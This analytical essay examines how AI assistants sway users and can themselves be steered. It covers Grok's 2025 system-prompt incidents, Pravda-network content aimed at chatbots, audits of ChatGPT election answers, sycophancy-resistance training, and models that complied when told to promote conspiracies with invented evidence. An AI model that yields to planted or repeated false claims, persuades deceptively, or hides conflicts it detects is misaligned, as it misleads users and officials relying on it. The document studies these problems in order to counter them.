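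One economic policy also poorly represents the range of subjects on which people seek advice. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending in Controlled Study* describes a trial with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in which Gemini 3 Pro swayed financial decisions most and health decisions least. The researchers thought safety training might have made its health answers cautious and repetitive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product when the chatbot labelled such products and the researchers had warned people about them. Concealment weakened the persuasion there too, but 40.7% still chose a sponsored product when the chatbot hid its persuasive aim. These people were there to choose a product, whereas Kalla's participants may have mentioned the policy only in passing.

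### A formula for the net effect

A simple formula separates the things that have to go wrong together:

net effect = N × a × e × d

N is the number of users, a is the share who ask about the subject, and e is the average effect on those who ask. The last term, d, is the share of askers the model pushes one way minus the share it pushes the other way, so d is 1 if the model pushes everyone in the same direction and 0 if it pushes equal shares each way.

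Kalla's 1 percentage point is an average over everyone who had the covert chatbot, whether or not the policy came up, so it already combines a and e. Suppose a million people use an assistant whose operator has told it to favour congestion charges. If the field result carries over, the net effect is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10,000 more supporters

In an evenly divided public, that would turn a tie into 51% against 49%.

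Now suppose the assistant pushes all its users towards the view they already hold, and 52% of them favour the charge. The pushes mostly cancel, so d is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, and the net effect falls to 400 people. The assumed size of each push comes from Kalla's study, in which the chatbot always argued against people's views, so it may not hold here. The count of 400 is also rather artificial, because people who already support the charge cannot switch to supporting it. The change would mostly appear as firmer opinions. The average attitude would move by about 0.001 standard deviations, while the gap between supporters and opponents would widen by 0.068.

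ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations seems to shift answers in this second way. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, reports an audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts in the final days before the 2026 US midterms. With memory switched on, answers to Democrats moved 0.11 standard deviations towards the Democratic side and answers to Republicans moved 0.08 towards the Republican side, although the Republican shift on its own could be due to chance. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the average answer would move by only 0.015, but answers to the two groups would be 0.19 further apart. These differences are small, and the effect on users' opinions would presumably be smaller still.

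Many people can also get similar advice without anyone steering the model. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a trial of about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their spending. The assistant generally recommended cutting back, and its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. This may have been good advice for any one household, but if millions followed it in the same month, shops would see a drop in sales. Here d is close to 1 because the assistant gives most people the same answer, so we cannot tell from the formula alone whether a common shift is harmful.

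### The difficulty of getting attention

Sceptics focus on a, the share of people the persuasion reaches. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and they trust the AI as a source by default. Outside the laboratory, most people close the door on persuaders or scroll past their messages.

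In campaign texting, few messages lead to conversations, which limits the total effect. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at Vector Political, which trains chatbots to canvass for Democrats, said the firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Even if every conversation were as effective as Kalla's open conversation, the formula gives 3,000,000 × 0.012 × 0.21, or roughly 7,500 people, about one for every 400 texts. Tadepalli cites another campaign that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

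Ads made with AI did no better in the midterms. Spending on them rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Tadepalli adds that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence campaigns also struggled, with three China-linked groups of accounts on X drawing attention mostly from their own circles.

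This is good evidence that AI-made material doesn't automatically find an audience, but it is weaker evidence about persuasion and hardly bears on steerable assistants. A video of a politician in fancy dress competes with everything else on a voter's phone, while people go to an assistant for advice. With a polling error of four points, the polls also couldn't detect an effect of 1 percentage point, like the one in the field experiment.

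Lower costs do not change this picture much. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and others that spending $1 million on chatbots would persuade 13,000 to 21,000 voters, compared with 10,000 by traditional methods. Any well-funded opponent could buy the same advantage. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that durable change in public opinion at scale will remain difficult.

However, the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. The developer of a popular assistant and the operator of a product built on it have already reached their users, so a campaign's costs are a poor guide to their own.

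### People who have already asked

People who ask AI for advice are already paying attention, but it is hard to establish how many do so on political questions. CITP Blog cites estimates that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the survey words the question. *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports a September survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, in which about one voter in five consulted chatbots on election news and voting. These estimates may leave out AI summaries in search results, which about 65% of Americans report seeing at least sometimes.

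Conversation logs avoid the problem of wording. Among the Rutgers volunteers, 47% had at least one conversation about politics, government or law in the year. But 53% of those conversations concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. These conversations are decision support, but the questions often have a correct answer, so they are not contested in the sense that matters here.

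People ask about health more often. It was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, more than any other subject, and 49% of the volunteers raised it at least once. A Gallup poll reported in PhillyVoice's *Young adults who use AI for mental health are more likely to have 'clinically significant' depression and anxiety* (2026) found that about one in four adults had used AI for medical information or advice in the past month. The Pew Research Center study *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

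Few users check an answer within the conversation, though some may check elsewhere, which would not appear in a chat log. The Rutgers volunteers asked for evidence in 0.22% of their political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. In 80% of the cases where they disputed an answer, they mostly asserted a view they already held. These findings support both sides of the argument. Users who never ask for evidence will not discover that three web pages share one sponsor, but those who simply restate their opinions are not being swayed much.

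None of these figures covers officials, for whom the relevant count is the number of people their decisions affect, not the number of users. Suppose transport officials in 200 cities face the same decision, and half of them consult an assistant that has shifted 18 points against the charge. If 22% of that shift passes through to them, those 100 officials become about 4 points more opposed. Suppose also that their ratings would otherwise have averaged 52 with a standard deviation of 24, and that they recommend going ahead when their rating is above 50. Support among them then falls from about 53% to 47%, so roughly seven cities get a different recommendation. If each has half a million residents, the change affects 3.5 million people, provided that the councils follow the advice.

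That result assumes d is 1. To achieve it with letters alone, someone would have to organise campaigns in all of those cities at once, which is much harder than making one change at the source.

### Steering at the source

Two public examples from 2025 involve Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's standing instructions, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, tighten the review and have staff monitor the bot's replies around the clock.

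In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, including praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model, which was active for 16 hours and had made the bot susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. One of the faulty instructions was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. In effect, xAI had made Grok easier to steer with third-party text for all users at once.

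People noticed both changes quickly because the results were grotesque or out of place. An instruction to be slightly less favorable to road pricing would stand out less, and publishing the standing instructions helps only if somebody reads them. The incidents show that a single change can slant the replies many users receive in the same direction, but not that those replies persuaded anyone.

Outsiders have also tried to influence chatbots by publishing large amounts of text online. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. The network publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, so NewsGuard concluded that the articles were aimed at AI models rather than people.

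Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues challenged this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated the disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. These references appeared mostly in answers on narrow subjects about which reliable outlets had published little. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the problem to these gaps in coverage rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

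The difference between 33% and 5% is probably due largely to the choice of questions. The second explanation is not very reassuring for the congestion charge. National newspapers have covered the war in Ukraine exhaustively, but perhaps only a trade association has written about how a charge would likely affect one city's shopping streets. An outsider could fill that gap with only a few pages. But most such gaps are local, so filling one would usually shift advice in one city, not in 200.

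### How to detect a common shift

A small shift shared by many users would be hard to detect in public opinion. A survey would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point between them, assuming the public is evenly divided. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people is far too small, and many other events would be moving opinion at the same time.

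A model's answers are easier to monitor than its users' opinions, because the model's stance usually moves further. A good starting point is the CITP audit, which used a browser extension to send questions through people's own accounts, so the answers reflected the real product with its hidden instructions and memory. The audit asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between runs. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of each answer without information about whether it had used memory.

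That comparison would miss a shift common to all users, however. If an operator's instruction or a change in training tilted every answer towards one party, the tilt would be present with memory on or off, so the difference between the two would stay the same. To find it, auditors have to repeat the same questions over time and look at the average answer.

The Princeton researchers repeated the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. According to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), ChatGPT named a candidate as better for the user's priorities in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the election, and most of those it named were Democrats. The share of answers to requests for voting advice that cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, fell from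 78% before the election to zero afterwards.

Some of this may have an innocent cause, since the second set of questions asked whom people should have voted for, and a chatbot may reasonably be less guarded after the polls close. But the audit detected a change that reached many users within two weeks, and a search for the cause could start with the citations that disappeared. A similar audit of advice on congestion charges could track the average rating, the sources the assistant cites and the number of separate organisations behind them. A sudden rise in citations of one trade association would be a warning sign even if the average rating had not yet changed.

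A developer could test whether users' opinions follow the model's by releasing a change to a random half of its users a few weeks early, then surveying both halves on the subjects where the model's answers changed. A developer with millions of users could feasibly recruit 39,000 people from each half. Outside researchers would struggle to do this because they can't control who gets an update. But the developer would be studying the effects of its own product, and it would have to ask users about their politics, which many might reasonably resent. An independent evaluator with access to the release schedule could run the survey instead and keep individual answers from the company.

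## What makes models and users harder to sway, and what it costs

Developers can train or instruct a model to be harder to sway, and operators can warn users or change what the model's answers show. Most of these remedies make good arguments less persuasive along with bad ones, and many studies measure only the effect on the bad ones.

### Why a single score misleads

Researchers usually test a model's resistance by giving it bad arguments against its correct answers and measuring the share of those answers it keeps, called the resistance rate. A model that never changes any answer gets a perfect score, so a two-sided test also measures the acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers the model corrects after reading good arguments.

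Suppose two assistants each answer 100 factual questions about transport and get 60 right. Testers then argue against the 60 right answers and correct the 40 wrong ones.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | An assistant that never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 54 of 60 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 4 of 40 (10%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
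| Right at the end | 58 | 86 | 60 |

A and B tie on resistance, but B finishes 28 answers ahead. A test of resistance alone would rank the assistant that never changes its answers above both.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for whether challenging a model improves its answers overall. If a is the share it gets right at first, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

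change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

which is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For assistant A, c and k are both 10%, so challenges help only if it starts with fewer than half its answers right. For B the threshold is about 89%. The better a model knows a subject, the more it has to lose from being challenged.

### Training for both rates

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduced DuET-PD, a two-sided test built from 1,300 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects and 946 on safety. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and seven small open models. If a model first answered a question correctly, it then received three messages arguing for a plausible wrong option; if it answered incorrectly, the messages argued for the right one. Some messages appealed to logic, evidence, experts, official bodies or emotion, and others simply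 repeated the claim. After each message, the researchers asked the question again but kept this check out of the conversation history.

GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the knowledge questions correctly at first and 27.32% after three misleading messages, so it kept about 49% of its correct answers. It accepted 85% of corrections. Llama 3.1 8B accepted almost 99% of corrections but kept only 3% of its correct answers, so it agreed with nearly everything. On the safety questions, GPT-4o had the opposite fault, keeping 88% of its correct answers but accepting only 26% of corrections.

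Across both sets of questions, repetition without evidence made the small open models abandon 76% of their right answers, compared with 74% for messages that cited evidence. The two OpenAI models abandoned more right answers in response to evidence (41%) than to repetition (32%).

Tan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of replies, rewarding the better reply in each pair. One version learned only to refute misleading messages, while a "holistic" version also learned to accept corrections. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had already tried something similar. They had two small models debate trivia questions in branching conversations, scored each reply by how many right answers it led to, and trained models on equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting persuasion.

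| Model and questions | Training | Resistance rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, trivia (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues) | None | 55% | 62% |
| | Resist only | 51% | 14% |
| | Both | 80% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge (Tan and colleagues) | None | 3% | 99% |
| | Resist only | 93% | 14% |
| | Both | 26% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety (Tan and colleagues) | None | 6% | 72% |
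| | Resist only | 99% | 1% |
| | Both | 86% | 70% |

Training only for resistance made all of these models nearly impossible to correct. Balanced training worked well on trivia and safety, but on knowledge questions the model still switched away from about three-quarters of its right answers. In Tan and colleagues' work, the share of questions answered correctly after misleading messages rose from 4% to 77% for safety, but only from 1% to 10% for knowledge.

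Testing only for resistance to false claims would have favored the wrong version of the larger Llama. On a separate set of false claims, the version trained only to resist adopted 15% and the balanced version 23%, but the resist-only version was worse at accepting corrections.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a balanced model decides when to give way. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted about 96% of its decisions. It generally switched when it already rated the alternative as more plausible. That is a good policy for trivia, where plausible answers are more often right. On the congestion charge, the same policy could lead the model to accept arguments that suit its default view and reject the rest.

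### What newer studies add

These experiments used models that are now old, but Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off in commercial models from 2026. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports it in medicine too, where models trained to stand firm on clinical questions can become harder to correct with valid evidence.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that other AI models disagreed with their answers. One wrong peer reversed 11% of correct answers to general-knowledge questions, and four wrong peers in agreement reversed 23%. Of the six remedies the researchers compared, the strongest existing one raised the resistance rate by 7.9 points but cut the acceptance rate by 15.3. They also wrote an instruction that seems well suited to the official's assistant, telling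 the model to judge on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and cut acceptance by 10.7. They explain that the model can't distinguish a confident wrong peer from a confident right one, so an instruction can only make it more or less likely to accept both.

The exception was asking models to reason step by step before answering. In mathematics and the physical sciences, where a model can work out an answer for itself, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it had little effect on either. An assistant therefore needs a way to check claims independently. It could check a claim about how congestion charges affect traffic against results from other cities, but it can't settle questions of value this way.

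Limiting models to short replies may exaggerate the trade-off. Lee challenged small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With room for only a few sentences, Qwen3 4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers and became slightly less accurate overall. When it could write about ten times as much, it corrected 43%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points even though it also abandoned a few more right answers. Five of Hussain and Nielbo's six remedies demanded an immediate answer, which may have made those remedies look less effective. But allowing longer replies only partly helps, because Hussain and Nielbo's models still showed the trade-off when they reasoned at length about obscure facts and very hard science questions.

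Training on both kinds of example doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to hold firm when users gave no evidence, to accept real evidence, or to do both. In one fact-checking test, training Llama 3.1 8B to hold firm cut unsupported changes by 33 points but also its acceptance of evidence by about 50. Training for both goals failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Adjusting a model's internal activity has similar side effects. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a change meant to reduce flattery also made the model agree less with true statements. In BASIL, training for consistency made a model defer more to third parties.

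A more promising approach separates the judgement from the wording. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested ways to make Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash engage more openly with users' views. Telling the models to do so moved their judgements towards the user's. When they instead wrote an answer first and then used a tool to rephrase it without changing the conclusion, they sounded much more open and their judgements hardly moved. In the same way, the official's assistant could acknowledge residents' worries about shops without lowering its rating to sound sympathetic.

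### Showing the disagreement

An assistant can also change what it tells the user, for example by presenting both sides, saying that its sources conflict, or declining to take a side. Each option reduces a slanted file's influence over the user, but makes the assistant somewhat less useful to someone who needs a recommendation.

Presenting both sides gives the official material but leaves them to judge it, and it can make a model habitually vague. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects, such as gun control and gun rights, and scored the answers for equal treatment and helpfulness. A model that hedges everything does well on the first score and badly on the second. Training Qwen3 14B on both raised its score for equal treatment from 21% to 62% and for helpfulness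 from 52% to 95%. GPT-5.5 scored 38% and 76%. An even-handed model can therefore still be helpful, at least as scored by an AI model. The requests were for writing that praised or criticised something, so the scores don't show whether an official would get better advice.

Saying that the sources conflict burdens the user much less, adding perhaps one sentence, but models may not do it even when asked. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small Qwen model pairs of documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any conflict before answering. It mentioned the conflict in only 35% of its answers, and in 22% it did so without picking a side. When one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another to 1989, it answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict. Signals inside the model suggested that choosing a source and disclosing the conflict were separate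 processes, so a model may be able to detect a disagreement and still not report it. Larger models may well do better, but the city should test whether a model discloses conflicts before relying on an instruction to do so.

When the sources agree because they all come from one side, the assistant has no conflict to report and needs information about who wrote them. Ordinary software can supply some of this by counting identical texts and the organisations behind them, so the answer could begin by stating that 340 letters share one template. The official still has to decide how much to discount the letters.

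If the assistant declines to take a side, the official gets no recommendation and, with a deadline, may rely on a quick impression of the same slanted letters. Cisneros-Velarde also notes that one-sided arguments can overcome a model's reluctance to answer, so the assistant might stay neutral when the file is empty but take a side after reading the campaign's letters.

### Warning the user

Warnings can make people harder to persuade, including by accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters hope. ChatGPT tried to change their minds while staying truthful. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed, and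 saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The warning cut persuasion by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). Of those who saw it, 22% reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who didn't, so if the economists are right, the warning left more people misinformed.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a less partisan message with 3,208 Americans. It explained that people can prompt AI models to persuade, and that such models may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a model instructed to change their views on housing or another political issue. The message cut the change in their attitudes by about 48% without significantly reducing their trust in AI. But the researchers did not test whether it also weakened helpful persuasion. In one of their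 two experiments, also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

In the writing-assistant study, by contrast, telling people about the bias did not reduce the shift in their views. One likely reason is that a forewarned user can dispute a chatbot's arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw their strongest warning wrote more and argued more. A suggested phrase contains no argument to dispute, and once accepted it becomes part of the user's own text. This can't fully explain the result, because people who accepted no suggestions shifted too. Still, a warning seems more likely to help the official when questioning the assistant than when drafting a briefing paper with it.

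Expertise may protect people from being swayed less than one would hope. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who enjoy thinking hard were more difficult to persuade, but experts in physics, logic or probability were no more resistant than anyone else. The official's ten years of experience in transport may help less than an uninterrupted hour to check the reasoning.

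### Requiring the model to be accurate

Instructing a model to be accurate changes the arguments it makes, whereas a warning relies on listeners, who often can't tell good arguments from bad. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 4.6 points when it was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.9 points without the instruction and 11.0 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

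Most other remedies lack this selectivity. Part of the effect came from the about 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o abandoned its assignment. Some developers have apparently built similar behaviour into their models. When the researchers told four newer models to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied.

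The rule worked because nearly all the theories were false, which left few true facts to defend them with. The model could still raise belief in a theory by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. The rule would do less on the congestion charge, where both sides have plenty of true facts.

### Does every remedy choose a default view?

Those who see steerability as ordinary responsiveness can object that any remedy protects somebody's starting point. Training a model to resist bad arguments requires someone to decide which arguments are bad. Trivia questions have an answer key, but a developer who rewards an assistant for staying at 60 on the congestion charge has in effect chosen 60. Warnings protect whatever the user already believed, including misconceptions. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that developers can approximate neutrality but can't fully achieve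 it, even by doing nothing.

A rule can govern how an answer changes without specifying what the answer should be. For example, the assistant should give the same rating regardless of which file it reads first, and it should treat a template from supporters the same way as one from opponents. An assistant whose initial rating is 60 and another whose initial rating is 30 could both comply. Supporters and opponents could both accept such rules before knowing which side would benefit.

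This reply is right but incomplete, because process rules also involve choices. To train for equal treatment, Phan and colleagues rewarded answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, both written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Different samples would have given a different midpoint. Counting a repeated argument only once also assumes that the number of people who make it is a separate matter. These choices are narrower than choosing a verdict on road pricing, and a developer can publish them for others to dispute. But they don't correct a fixed bias, because an assistant that always favours the charge could pass every consistency test.

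### Applying the remedies to the congestion charge

The city could start by changing the file, which is easier than changing the model. Software could merge the 340 identical letters into one and record how many residents signed it. If the copies caused 15 points of the 18-point change, the assistant's rating would return to 57, and the assistant would still be as open to new arguments as before. An organiser could get around this by having an AI model reword each letter, so the software would also need to group letters that make the same points.

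The assistant could then look up what happened to traffic and trade in other cities before it reads any submissions, and write out its reasoning before it gives a rating. Hussain and Nielbo expect looking things up to improve both resistance and acceptance, though they have not tested this. The official would wait longer for an answer.

The answer could still include a recommendation. It might rate the charge at 57, down from 60 before the assistant read the letters, because one objection about deliveries was new to the assistant. It could add that 340 of the 400 submissions came from one campaign, and that an official who gives commuters' costs much more weight than children's health should reject the charge. This takes a minute longer to read than a bare number, but the official can see what changed the rating and disagree with it.

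A general warning about AI is less selective. A warning as effective as Orchinik and Rand's would cut a 4-point shift in the official's view to about 2, and might do so even if the shift came from a sound new traffic study.

If the city still wants a firmer model, it should ask the vendor for both rates, measured on transport questions with known answers when the model has enough room to reason. It should also ask for separate results on arguments for and against road pricing, because a model with good average rates could still accept corrections from only one side.
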